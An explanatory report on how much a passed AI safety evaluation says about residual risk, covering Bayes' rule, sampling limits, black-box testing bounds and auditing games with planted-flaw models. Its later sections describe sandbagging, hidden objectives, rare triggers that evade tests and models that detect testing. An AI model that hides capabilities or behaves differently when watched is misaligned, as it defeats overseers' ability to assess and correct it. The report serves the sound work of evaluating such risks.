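# Residual Risk After a Passed AI Safety Evaluation: From Uncertain False-Negative Rates to Claims About Deployed Models

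## What does passing a safety evaluation say about whether a model is unsafe?

A safety evaluation is a test, run by an AI developer, a government institute or an outside laboratory, of whether an AI model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous. The raw result is usually a set of scores. Somebody then has to decide whether to release the model, so the scores are turned into a pass or a fail. For example, *AILuminate* (2025) describes a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons whose designers reduce all the results to a single top-level grade, so that people without technical training can answer yes-or-no questions such as whether to release or buy a system.

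An evaluation will sometimes fail a safe model and sometimes pass an unsafe one. In June 2025, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledged that current tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. A model that passes therefore still has some probability of being unsafe, the residual risk. As with a negative medical screening result, this probability depends on how often the evaluation errs and how likely the model was to be unsafe before the test.

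### Four outcomes

A model is either safe or unsafe, and it either passes or fails the evaluation, so there are four possible outcomes. The result is correct when a safe model passes or an unsafe model fails. It is a *false pass* when an unsafe model passes and a *false alarm* when a safe model fails.

The *false-negative rate*, β, is the probability that an unsafe model passes, and the *false-positive rate*, α, is the probability that a safe model fails. The names come from medicine, where a "negative" result means that the test found nothing, so a pass is the negative result of a safety evaluation. Doctors more often quote a test's sensitivity, which is 1 − β, and its specificity, which is 1 − α.

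Both error rates give the probability of a verdict when we already know whether the model is safe or unsafe. The person deciding whether to release a model knows the verdict but not whether the model is unsafe. The *prior probability*, π, is the probability that the model is unsafe before the result is known. For a whole population of models, the share that is unsafe is called the *prevalence*. The *residual risk*, ρ, is the probability that a model is unsafe given that it passed.

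Other error rates have similar names. AILuminate's developers, for example, try to minimise a "false-safe rate", which is how often their automated judge classes a rule-breaking response as harmless. This rate applies to single responses. It contributes to β, because a judge that misses bad responses makes it easier for a bad model to pass, but the two numbers can differ greatly.

### What counts as unsafe

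These symbols have no values until someone defines "unsafe". Many evaluations test for a capability, meaning something the model can do when testers prompt and equip it well. The developer sets a threshold and treats any model above it as dangerous. In August 2026, for instance, OpenAI required its strictest security safeguards for work on its Astra models because it had determined that they "may have a critical level of cyber capability". Other evaluations test for a disposition to misbehave, which researchers call a propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes a propensity as what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. The Singapore Consensus calls for tests of both, since the likelihood that a dangerous capability causes harm depends on the system's propensity to use it.

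Capability and propensity can vary independently. *PropensityBench* (2025) examines what models would do under pressure if they had dangerous tools, and finds that general capability is largely unrelated to safe behaviour. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that systems with similar capability profiles differed predictably in task performance because they differed in propensities such as risk aversion. The two definitions of "unsafe" also use different kinds of limits. A capability threshold has danger on only one side, while the propensity battery gives each test item a lower and an upper limit, because too little or too much of a trait like risk aversion can cause failure. A model that passes a capability evaluation has therefore not passed a test of its dispositions, and each definition needs its own π, β and α.

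Moving the threshold for "unsafe" changes π, β and α even if the test stays the same. If a developer raises the level of hacking skill that counts as unsafe, borderline models drop out of the unsafe group and π falls. The remaining unsafe models are the best at hacking and probably the easiest to catch, so β is likely to fall too. The borderline models now count as safe, but some of them will still fail the test, which raises α. A false-negative rate therefore can't be used without the definition of "unsafe" behind it.

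Whether a passed evaluation was a false pass depends on how "unsafe" is defined. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company gave some of its staff access to a model trained for long-running tasks, saw novel failures that its existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and paused access. If "unsafe" means "takes seriously unwanted actions during long tasks", the model was a false pass for any evaluation that cleared it. But if the word covers only the misbehaviour those evaluations tested for, their results may have been correct, and the danger was outside their scope. This narrower definition would make the false-negative rate β look lower without making the model any safer for its users.

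The definition of "unsafe" should be fixed in the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The United Kingdom formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and other safety-critical industries adopted them later. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a safety case usually consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them. The claim might be that a model cannot carry out a certain harmful task, and the evidence might be an evaluation that it passed. The argument must then explain why the pass supports the claim, and a calculation of residual risk can be part of that explanation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that safety cases for advanced AI rely too heavily on tests at the point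 of deployment. It points out that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that testing is only one step among many. This is a fair criticism of how much developers rely on a pass, but calculation is still needed to determine how strongly a pass supports the claim.

### Counting to the residual risk

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models are unsafe, so π is 10%, and that the evaluation has a false-negative rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 5%. These figures are hypothetical.

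| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models | 20 (false passes) | 80 | 100 |
| Safe models | 855 | 45 (false alarms) | 900 |
| All models | 875 | 125 | 1,000 |

Of the 100 unsafe models, 20 pass. Of the 900 safe models, 5% fail and 855 pass. In total 875 models pass, 20 of them unsafe, and 20 out of 875 is 2.3%. The evaluation has cut the probability that the model is unsafe from 10% to 2.3%. (A fail is not conclusive either: 80 of the 125 failing models, or 64%, are in fact unsafe.)

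The general formula comes from the same count with letters in place of numbers. Out of N models, Nπ are unsafe and Nπβ of those pass. Another N(1 − π) are safe and N(1 − π)(1 − α) of those pass. Divide the unsafe passes by all the passes, and N cancels:

ρ = πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)(1 − α))

This is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. The example uses counts out of 1,000 models because most people make mistakes when they start from percentages. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which physicians estimated the chance of colon cancer after a positive screening test. One of the 24 physicians given probabilities came close to the correct answer of about 5%, while 16 of another 24 given the same information as counts of patients got it right.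 Counts are easier to use because they already include part of the multiplication.

There is a second way to write the rule, in odds. The odds that a model is unsafe are the probability that it is unsafe divided by the probability that it is safe, so a prior of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. After a pass:

odds after the pass = prior odds × β / (1 − α)

In the running example the multiplier, which statisticians call a likelihood ratio, is 0.20 / 0.95, or about 0.21. Multiplying the prior odds of 1/9 by this ratio gives odds of 0.0234, the same proportion as 20 unsafe passes to 855 safe ones. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability, again 2.3%. The odds form keeps the evaluation's contribution, β / (1 − α), separate from prior beliefs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses this form to weigh a clean result in red teaming, the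 practice of attacking a model with hostile prompts to provoke harmful output.

### A false-negative rate is not a risk

In the example, a passing model has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe, even though β is 20%. Reading β as the chance that a passing model is unsafe confuses the probability of a pass given an unsafe model with the probability of an unsafe model given a pass. Psychologists call this mistake the inverse fallacy, and professional training protects only weakly against it. In *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026) gave eight diagnostic problems to 30 physicians and 56 students. Depending on the problem, between 65% and 93% of participants answered wrongly, and wrong answers still outweighed right ones when the researchers weighted them by confidence. Those problems concerned positive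 results, but the same mistake is easy to make with a pass.

Taking β for the residual risk overstates the danger in the running example, but it can also understate it. With the same evaluation and a prior probability above roughly 54% that the model is unsafe, the residual risk is higher than β, which is 20%.

### The same pass means different things for different models

The prior probability enters the formula directly, so one evaluation with fixed error rates supports very different conclusions. With β at 20% and α at 5% throughout, the formula gives:

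| Prior probability π | Residual risk ρ after a pass |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 30% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 17.4% |
| 90% | 65.5% |

In medical screening, the chance that a negative result is wrong depends on how common the condition is. *Screening for Alcohol Problems* discusses a questionnaire for which a negative result left a 2% probability of at-risk drinking in a population where 10% drank at that level, and a 4% probability where 20% did. *How to Ease the Pain*, a guide for makers of diagnostic tests, gives the example of a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Its negative results are correct 89% of the time if half the population has the condition, and 99% of the time if 5% has it. The guide warns manufacturers against comparing tests by such figures unless the populations match.

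A low residual risk after a passed AI safety evaluation may come mostly from a low prior probability that the model is unsafe, and owe little to the evaluation. *Questioning the "SPIN and SNOUT" rule in clinical testing* makes this point about a rule taught to medical students, that a negative result on a highly sensitive test rules the disease out. The rule works only where the disease is uncommon, and there even an insensitive test's negatives are mostly correct. A developer who starts from a prior of 1% and reports a residual risk of 1% has learned nothing from the test. Choosing the prior is difficult and has its own literature, and developers have an interest in choosing a low one.

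The analysis so far treats β and α as fixed features of the evaluation. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* recommends treating sensitivity and specificity as stable for practical purposes, but cautions that they can vary somewhat between populations. This caveat matters more for AI models because β is uncertain, often highly so.

### When a pass lowers the risk, and when it does not

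A pass lowers the probability that a model is unsafe only if unsafe models pass less often than safe ones (β is smaller than 1 − α). If the two rates are equal, the multiplier is 1 and the odds don't change. If 95% of the unsafe models in the running example passed, the same rate as for the safe ones, there would be 95 unsafe passes and 855 safe passes. The probability that a model that passed is unsafe would then be 95 out of 950, which is the original 10%. If 99% of the unsafe models passed, a pass would raise that probability slightly, to 10.4%.

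β alone is therefore not enough to judge an evaluation. Kaur compares two red-teaming procedures, with invented numbers, that each succeed against 90% of unsafe models. One of them also succeeds against 10% of safe models and the other against 85%. If a success counts as a fail, β is 10% for both. Starting from a prior of 10%, a pass leaves a residual risk of 1.2% with the first procedure and 6.9% with the second, because an attack that nearly always works on safe models too gives little reason, when it does not work, to think the model in hand is safe. A developer who reports only how often its attacks succeed against known unsafe models has supplied half of the ratio.

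A small false-positive rate matters much less. *Quantifying SARS‐CoV‐2 Infection Risk Within the Google/Apple Exposure Notification Framework* used the same formula to estimate how likely infection remained after a negative covid-19 test, and took α as negligible. Setting α to zero in the running example lowers the residual risk from 2.3% to 2.2%, while setting it to 50% would raise the risk to 4.3%. A stricter evaluation that fails more safe models makes a pass more reassuring only if it also catches enough additional unsafe models.

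### Probability of being unsafe, rate of harm, expected harm

The residual risk is the probability that a model is unsafe even though it passed the evaluation. It doesn't measure how often an unsafe model would do harm or how severe that harm would be. Reports on evaluations often conflate these three quantities.

Many red-teaming benchmarks measure the rate of harmful behaviour per use. Kaur uses the example of AdvBench, a public set of 520 hostile prompts. If a model produces no harmful output on any of them, and the prompts count as independent trials, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.57%, or about one in 174. Because this result only bounds a rate, the tester must define "unsafe" as a particular rate before converting it into a residual risk. Kaur tries a rate of one in 1,000 for the unsafe model and half that for the safe one, and finds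 a likelihood ratio of 0.77. Combined with the 10% prior of the running example, that leaves a residual risk of 7.9%, because the unsafe model misbehaves so rarely that 520 prompts will more often than not miss it. If the unsafe rate is one in 100 and the safe rate is again half that, the same result lowers the risk to 0.8%, but a safe model would then pass all 520 prompts only about 7% of the time.

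Even a rate "per use" can be measured in several ways, such as per prompt or per response. Kaur recounts that Anthropic, in its model card for Claude 2, reported sampling five responses to each of 328 held-out prompts, 1,640 in all. On four prompts, the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That is about 1.2% of prompts, but we cannot calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users encounter, from these figures.

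Expected harm depends on severity as well as probability. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, records how often a model refuses harmful requests and how severe its answers are when it complies. It reports the two separately because severity alone would not distinguish a model that almost never complies from one that almost always does. Multiplying the frequency of compliance by the severity gives an expected harm for one model on the test's queries. When nobody knows whether the model is unsafe, the calculation also needs to include the probability that it is unsafe as a factor.

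Suppose a model has passed with a residual risk of 2.3%, and that it does something harmful once in 10,000 uses on average if it is unsafe and never if it is safe. Over a million uses, the expected number of harmful events is 2.3% of 100, or 2.3. That average combines a 97.7% chance of no harmful events with a 2.3% chance of about 100, because every use involves the same model, which is either safe or unsafe. Expected harm is the expected number of events multiplied by the average damage per event. A model with a lower residual risk can easily have a higher expected harm if more people use it or if its failures are worse.

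### A probability about one model

The model awaiting release either has the dangerous property or lacks it. A residual risk of 2.3% for that one model can mean two things.

The 2.3% can be read as a frequency, meaning that among many similar models tested in the same way, 2.3% of those that passed would be unsafe. In principle, somebody could check this by counting, but they would need a population to count and a reason to treat this model as an ordinary member of it. The 1,000 models in the running example are only an aid to calculation. Hoffrage and colleagues stress that their natural frequencies come from drawing cases at random from a larger group, and advanced AI models are not drawn that way. A developer releases a handful a year, and each differs from the last in ways that may matter for safety.

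On the other reading, the figure is a degree of belief, meaning how confident a person should be that the model is unsafe, given the prior, the error rates and the pass. Someone with this belief should consider about 43 to 1 fair odds against the model being unsafe. No count can disprove such a statement about a single model, but critics can dispute its inputs. They can also check, over many such statements, whether claims given a 2% probability turn out to be true about 2% of the time.

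Medicine uses both meanings of the prior probability. Prevalence describes the screened population, while a doctor who knows a patient's family history starts from a different probability for that patient. The formula is valid for either meaning, but each needs a different justification, and for a new and unusual model the prior can generally only be a degree of belief. Two assessors can then disagree without either making an arithmetic error. One starts at 10% and ends at 2.3%, while a more worried colleague starts at 30% and ends at 8.3%. If they accept the same error rates, they agree that the pass multiplied the odds by 0.21 and disagree only about the prior. Kaur's template for reporting a clean red-teaming result therefore includes the prior odds as well as the likelihood ratio.

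## How well can an evaluation's false-negative rate be known?

The running example took a false-negative rate, β, of 20% as given, but real developers have to estimate it. An unsafe model can pass an evaluation because testers run it too few times and see only harmless behaviour by chance, or because their methods can't bring out the dangerous behaviour however often they repeat them. Developers can calculate the first, sampling part of β from the evaluation's design. The second, systematic part is much harder to estimate because it takes experiments on models that researchers already know to be unsafe.

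### Too few runs

Suppose the safety case counts a model as unsafe if it does harm in at least 1% of runs, and a model passes if it does no harm in 300 runs. A model with a harm rate of exactly 1% has a 0.99 probability of doing no harm in any one run. If the runs are independent, it passes with probability 0.99^300, or 4.9%. Models with higher harm rates are less likely to pass, so under this definition the probability of missing an unsafe model through sampling alone is at most 4.9%.

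Detecting a rarer harm takes more runs, in inverse proportion to its rate. Kaur calculates that keeping the miss probability below 5% takes 299 runs if the unsafe model does harm 1% of the time, 2,995 runs at 0.1%, and 29,956 at 0.01%. Public test sets are too small to meet this standard for the rarer harms. StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, has about a 73% chance of missing a model that does harm on one prompt in 1,000. The largest of the eight test sets Kaur examines has 2,100 items and would still have a 12% chance of missing that model.

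The miss probability also depends on the rule for passing. If the developer tolerates one harmful run in 300, the miss probability for the 1% model rises from 4.9% to 19.8%. Tolerating none causes more false alarms. A model that does harm once in 1,000 runs is safe under this definition, but it would fail the 300-run test 26% of the time. The running example's false-positive rate of 5% would require a safe model to do harm no more than about once in 5,850 runs.

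All these figures assume independent runs, which test sets rarely provide. Kaur notes that designers often write prompts from a modest number of templates, so a model that handles one prompt in a family safely will probably handle the others safely too. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of a family and r is the correlation within it. With 300 prompts in 12 families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the set is about as informative as 88 independent prompts. The miss probability for the 1% model would then be about 41%. Kaur warns that this shortcut is rough and prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the rate of harm vary from family to family. In the same example, the beta-binomial gives about 23%, still several times the 4.9% calculated by treating all 300 prompts as independent.

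In red teaming, Kaur counts a hundred messages from one expert, each chosen in light of the last reply, as one trial. A second independent trial requires someone else to start from the beginning.

### Failures that more runs cannot fix

The calculation so far assumes that the unsafe model does harm at its true rate during the test. Whether it does depends on elicitation, the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out what a model can do. Suppose there is a 15% chance that the testers' elicitation never brings out the danger. In that case the unsafe model passes for certain. In the other 85% of cases it passes only by luck. Writing s for the chance of systematic failure, p for the rate of harm and n for the number of runs:

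β = s + (1 − s)(1 − p)^n

For 300 runs this gives 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.049, or 19.2%, close to the running example's 20%. The 15% is hypothetical, like the other inputs.

| Clean runs needed to pass | Miss probability from sampling alone | Total β |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60.5% | 66.4% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 46.1% |
| 300 | 4.9% | 19.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 15.0% |

β stays above 15% however many runs the testers add. Past a few hundred runs, better elicitation lowers β more than adding runs does. Going from 300 runs to 1,000 lowers β from 19.2% to 15.0%, while halving the chance of systematic failure at 300 runs lowers it to 12.0%.

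Nobody can calculate s from the evaluation's results alone. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited a capability as well as possible. A model that failed a task may succeed after further training or with better scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). The paper concludes that evaluations cannot establish an upper limit on what a model can do, and that failure to elicit a capability is not strong evidence of its absence. It considers the problem less serious for misuse than for models that might act on their own, because evaluators of misuse need only consider what human users could elicit.

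This argument rules out certainty about s, but not an estimate. If a team's methods have revealed a hidden capability in most of the models known to have one, that record is some evidence about s. But the record comes from other models, so the developer has to argue that they resemble the one being evaluated.

### Declaring a capability absent

Developers often want to claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) treats this claim as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator chooses a threshold rate p₀, runs the model n times and counts its successes. If a model with a success rate of p₀ or more would be very unlikely to succeed so few times, the evaluator may conclude that the true rate is below p₀. When there are no successes, the arithmetic is the same as before, and the evaluator needs at least 299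 runs to conclude at 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. An underpowered evaluation has too few trials to have a good chance of establishing that a capability is absent, even when it is. The developers who relied on those evaluations may have been right about their models, but the evaluations had too few trials to support such strong claims.

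False-negative rates are hard to measure partly because a single run of a long task can be expensive. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi therefore adapt the sequential probability ratio test, in which the evaluator checks the evidence after every run and stops once it is strong enough. They report that this test gives the same guarantees with up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

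An evaluator who checks the results after each run can often stop sooner than one who fixes the number of runs in advance. Suppose that an unsafe model succeeds in 1% of runs and a safe one in 0.1%, and that the evaluator accepts a 5% chance of passing the unsafe model and a 5% chance of failing the safe one. After each run, the evaluator updates the ratio of how probable the results are for the unsafe model to how probable they are for the safe one. A run without a success multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.999, and a success multiplies it by ten. The model passes when the ratio falls below 0.05/0.95 and fails when it rises above 0.95/0.05. With no successes, it passes after 326 runs. One success adds about 254 runs, and two within the first 185 or so fail the model. A safe model needs roughly 390 runs on average, whereas a fixed-length test with the same error limits needs 628 and passes the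 model if it succeeds in no more than two.

Testing for several capabilities raises the requirement again, because each test is another chance to wrongly declare a capability absent. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi provide two standard corrections. The simpler, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error probability by the number of capabilities. An evaluator who tests for ten and wants at most a 5% chance of wrongly clearing any of them must hold each test to 0.5%. At a threshold rate of 1%, that takes 528 clean runs per capability instead of 299.

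These tests address only the sampling part of β. They bound the model's success rate with the prompts and tools the evaluators gave it, and better elicitation could raise that rate.

### Models just over the line

An evaluation misses some unsafe models more often than others, although this report has so far treated β as a single number. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models the miss probability as depending on how dangerous the AI system is. It places danger on a single scale, y, and describes a set of tests by a sensitivity function r(y), which is high at the levels of danger the tests detect well. In this model, tests for levels above the system's true level always come back negative. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level that any test detects, so it can be too low but never too high.

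If a system's true level y lies above a danger threshold y*, the evaluators miss the crossing when every test between the threshold and the true level fails to detect anything. In this model the probability of that is:

miss probability = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y

If sensitivity is constant at 2 per unit of danger, a system 1.5 units above the threshold has a 5% chance of going undetected. The chance is 37% at 0.5 units above and 82% at 0.1 units. It approaches 100% as the distance above the threshold approaches zero, however sensitive the tests are. A range of danger that no test covers adds nothing to the integral, so a system can become more dangerous within that range without becoming easier to detect.

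An evaluation's overall β is therefore an average over the unsafe models it might be used to test. The same tests can have a β of 5% for extremely unsafe models and 80% for marginally unsafe ones. Bova and colleagues do not claim to know r for any real evaluation. They expect it will usually be hard to quantify the distribution of results accurately, and see their model as useful for comparing how well tests cover different levels of danger. Real dangers may also not fit on one scale, since one AI model may be better at hacking and another at biology.

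### What no finite test can establish

Some limits hold for any black-box evaluation, where the testers see only the model's outputs. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) shows that these limits depend on the kind of claim the testers want to make.

Claims about average behaviour are the easy case, because testers who draw independent samples from a fixed source of tasks can estimate the model's average performance on that source without assuming anything about how the model works. Real use involves many sources, such as different groups of users, and good results on one don't guarantee good results on another. In the worst case, certifying a model on m unrelated sources takes on the order of m times as many tests as certifying it on one. If the sources overlap enough for one pool of tests to represent them all, the number of tests may need to grow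 only with the logarithm of m.

The other kind of claim is that a model follows a rule everywhere, or breaks it on at most a few inputs. Wu and colleagues prove that black-box testing cannot in general support such claims. Their proof compares a model that never fails with one that fails only on a small block of consecutive inputs at a random location. The two give identical results unless the testers query an input inside the block. If inputs are 30 binary digits long, there are about 1.07 billion of them, and a million queries have at most a one in four chance of hitting a failing block of 267. Whatever the testers conclude from a million clean results, they will be wrong about one of the two models. The failing model can be simple, since it needs only a small circuit that checks whether the input lies between two numbers.

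Knowledge about the model can remove the problem. Wu and colleagues give the example of a class of functions in which any two members disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If testers know that the system belongs to this class, a few random queries will expose an incorrect system. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for large language models. How a safety case defines harmful behavior therefore matters a great deal, because sampling can test whether a model does harm in at least 1% of runs on a kind of task, but not whether it would do harm on some input.

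Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a model that misbehaves only when its input contains a trigger that is rare in testing and common in use. Let ε be the share of test inputs with the trigger, δ the share of real inputs with it, and L the difference in average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, between inputs with the trigger and inputs without it. The testers draw m inputs at random and estimate the harm the model will do in use. For either the safe or the unsafe model, their average error will be at least:

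(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

The last factor is the chance of never drawing the trigger, the same expression as the sampling part of β. Suppose the trigger occurs in one in 1,000 test inputs and 20% of real inputs, and always leads to harm that otherwise never happens. The two models' true rates of harm are then 0% and 20%. After 100 test inputs, any estimation method has an average error of at least 4.5 percentage points for at least one of them. It takes about 3,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once, and testers may not know they need that many, because they can't tell from clean results how rare the trigger is.

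Choosing each question based on earlier answers does not always help. If the trigger inputs are scattered at random, testers who ask m questions have a probability of at most mε of finding one, however cleverly they choose the questions. A trigger in a real model might be a subject or a language, which would give a skilled tester more clues about where to look.

The bound depends on the strong assumptions that the unsafe model behaves exactly like a safe one without the trigger, and that the testers have no samples of real use. Srivastava acknowledges that the models are worst-case constructions and that the result does not imply that ordinary training produces them. The bound shows what β could be if such a model existed, but not how likely such a model is. That likelihood matters more if the trigger is any sign that the model is not being tested.

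### Ten out of ten

To estimate an evaluation's false-negative rate, researchers can run it on models they know to be unsafe. Few such models are available, so researchers make planted-flaw models by deliberately training models to have a known dangerous property. They call these model organisms, by analogy with the animals that biologists study. Kaur calls the same idea a positive control and considers it essential for interpreting a clean result. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report how often their procedures detect them.

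Suppose that an evaluation catches ten planted-flaw models out of ten. The natural estimate of β is zero, but ten models are too few to justify it. If the true β were 20%, the evaluation would still catch all ten with probability 0.8^10, or 11%. To find the highest β that is compatible with the result at 95% confidence, set the probability of catching all n models to 5% and solve:

(1 − β)^n = 0.05, so β = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

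For ten models this gives 26%. It is the same formula that gave the number of clean runs, with models in place of runs.

| Unsafe models tested, all caught | β could still be as high as (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

To show that β is below the running example's 20%, a developer needs to run the evaluation on 14 unsafe models, and it must catch every one. A single miss in a sample this small raises the upper limit on β considerably. If the evaluation catches nine of ten unsafe models, the estimate of β is 10%, but the upper limit is 39%.

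The bound also assumes that the ten models are independent draws from the population of unsafe models the evaluation is meant to catch. Ten variants of one model, all trained the same way, may produce correlated results, as prompts written from one template can. Testing the same planted-flaw model a hundred times measures β only for that model.

### Auditing games

Published experiments on models with planted flaws have fallen well short of catching ten out of ten. Several are auditing games, in which one team prepares models and another tries to discover what is hidden in them. Taylor, Black and colleagues ran one at the UK AI Security Institute with collaborators from the research group FAR.AI and from Anthropic (*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on an evaluation. It directly threatens capability evaluations, because a model that hides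 a dangerous skill will pass them.

The main game used five models. Two underperformed on at least one test, and three were benign. To make the auditors' task harder, some of the models, including two of the benign ones, were given odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages. The auditors estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging. A verdict was correct if the estimate was at least 90% for a sandbagging model or at most 50% for a benign one. In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In the second, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models.

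| | Sandbagging models missed | Benign models wrongly suspected |
|---|---|---|
| Without training the models | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| With training | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

The auditors classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, they were confident that only one model should be deployed, and it was one of the two that were sandbagging. Because every benign model had failed, a pass from these auditors would have been evidence that a model was unsafe.

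In the second phase, the evaluators caught the model they had missed before, but their suspicion of the other sandbagging model fell from 93% to 49%. They ran out of time to train that model on the one task where it underperformed. Later analysis suggested that this training would probably have exposed the sandbagging.

The most encouraging result was that training on a single correct demonstration of the test task brought out the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved benign models too, so a rise in score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This may not matter much for a capability evaluation, because evaluators can often measure what a model can do without knowing why it scored badly earlier. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this technique as a precaution, but warn that capabilities may be easier to elicit from models with planted flaws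 than from models that sandbag because of goals they acquired in training.

They also state that detection rates can't be quantified from ten models, five of them from a trial game, and a single team of auditors. One miss out of two sandbagging models in the main game is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any β from about 1% to 99%. Both of those models came from the same base model, and the tests had clear right answers, whereas sandbagging on open-ended tasks may be harder to spot. The study is good evidence that competent auditors can fail badly, but it doesn't support 50% as an estimate of β.

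*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger experiment that replaces the human auditors with an AI agent, so researchers can repeat the investigation as often as they like. They built 56 planted-flaw models, with four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, and used different training methods to produce the four. The behaviours range from constant flattery to a secret preference for one country's interests. The agent questions a model at length, sometimes with an extra tool, and then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The investigation succeeds if another language model judges any of the guesses correct. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

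With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool, which has a second model generate many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Several tools that inspect or alter a model's internals did less well, and one lowered the agent's success rate to 22.3%. How researchers had planted the behaviour mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over the tools, the success rate was 51.3% on the easiest of the four types of model and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

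Success rates varied widely between behaviours, which shows why the systematic part of β should be treated separately. If every investigation had an independent 35.5% chance of success, 16 of them would almost always find the behaviour at least once. But with conversation alone, the agent identified excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, and a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17 of 64. In one type of model, it found a hidden scepticism about AI regulation once in 16 attempts. Two of the tools raised that to 15 in 16, so changing a weak method would have helped much more than repeating it.

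A success rate of 58% does not imply a β of 42%. The agent knew there was something to find, and it had ten guesses. In a real evaluation, someone would have to recognise the correct guess among nine wrong ones. But an evaluator might also rightly fail a model for worrying behaviour without working out exactly what caused it. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the experiment gives no false-positive rate. Sheshadri and colleagues add that their main results come from a single base model and that a better-designed agent would probably find more.

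In an earlier auditing game, run by Samuel Marks and colleagues in 2025, three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward system. That is a better record than in the sandbagging game, but it concerns only one model. The result shows that auditors can succeed, but it doesn't establish a detection rate for other models or other kinds of flaw.

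### From planted flaws to flaws that arise in training

A developer who uses such results has to assume that the evaluation would miss the flaws that matter about as often as it misses planted ones. Medical researchers call the weakness in this assumption spectrum bias. Early studies of a diagnostic test often compare patients who are plainly ill with healthy volunteers. Doctors later use the same test on people with mild or early disease, and on people with other conditions that resemble it. The test then performs worse than it did in the studies.

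The effect can be large. Suppose that a test detects 95% of advanced cases of a disease and 50% of early ones. In a study where 80% of the patients have advanced disease, its false-negative rate is 14%. In a clinic where only 20% do, the rate is 41%. Both figures are correct for the patients behind them. (The numbers are invented.)

Models with planted flaws resemble patients who are plainly ill, because researchers choose models that clearly have the flaw. In the sandbagging game, a model counted as sandbagging only if its score on some test rose by at least ten percentage points once its hidden ability was unlocked. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that each of their models showed its behaviour more strongly than the original model did. Researchers need such checks to know which models are unsafe, but the checks leave out marginal cases, which tests miss most often in Bova and colleagues'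 model.

Spectrum bias also affects false-positive rates. Healthy volunteers are easy to recognize as healthy, and AI models with no peculiarities are easy to recognize as benign. Taylor and colleagues avoided this problem by giving some of their benign models strange behaviors, much as a careful medical study includes patients who have similar symptoms but a different disease. The auditors then suspected all three benign models, which suggests that false-positive rates measured on unremarkable models may be far too low.

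In medicine the direction of the error is usually predictable, because severe disease is easier to detect, but for AI models it is uncertain. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their models may be easier to audit than naturally flawed ones, because narrow training changes a small and recognisable part of a model's internals, while a flaw that emerged over the whole of training could be more diffuse. Taylor and colleagues see reasons on both sides. Their sandbagging models had learned to underperform without writing out any reasoning that auditors could find. A model that reasoned its way to sandbagging might reveal it in that reasoning, or it might notice attempts at elicitation and resist them. Kaur adds that the measured detection rate will be too high if the model under evaluation can tell that it is being tested and the planted-flaw model could not.

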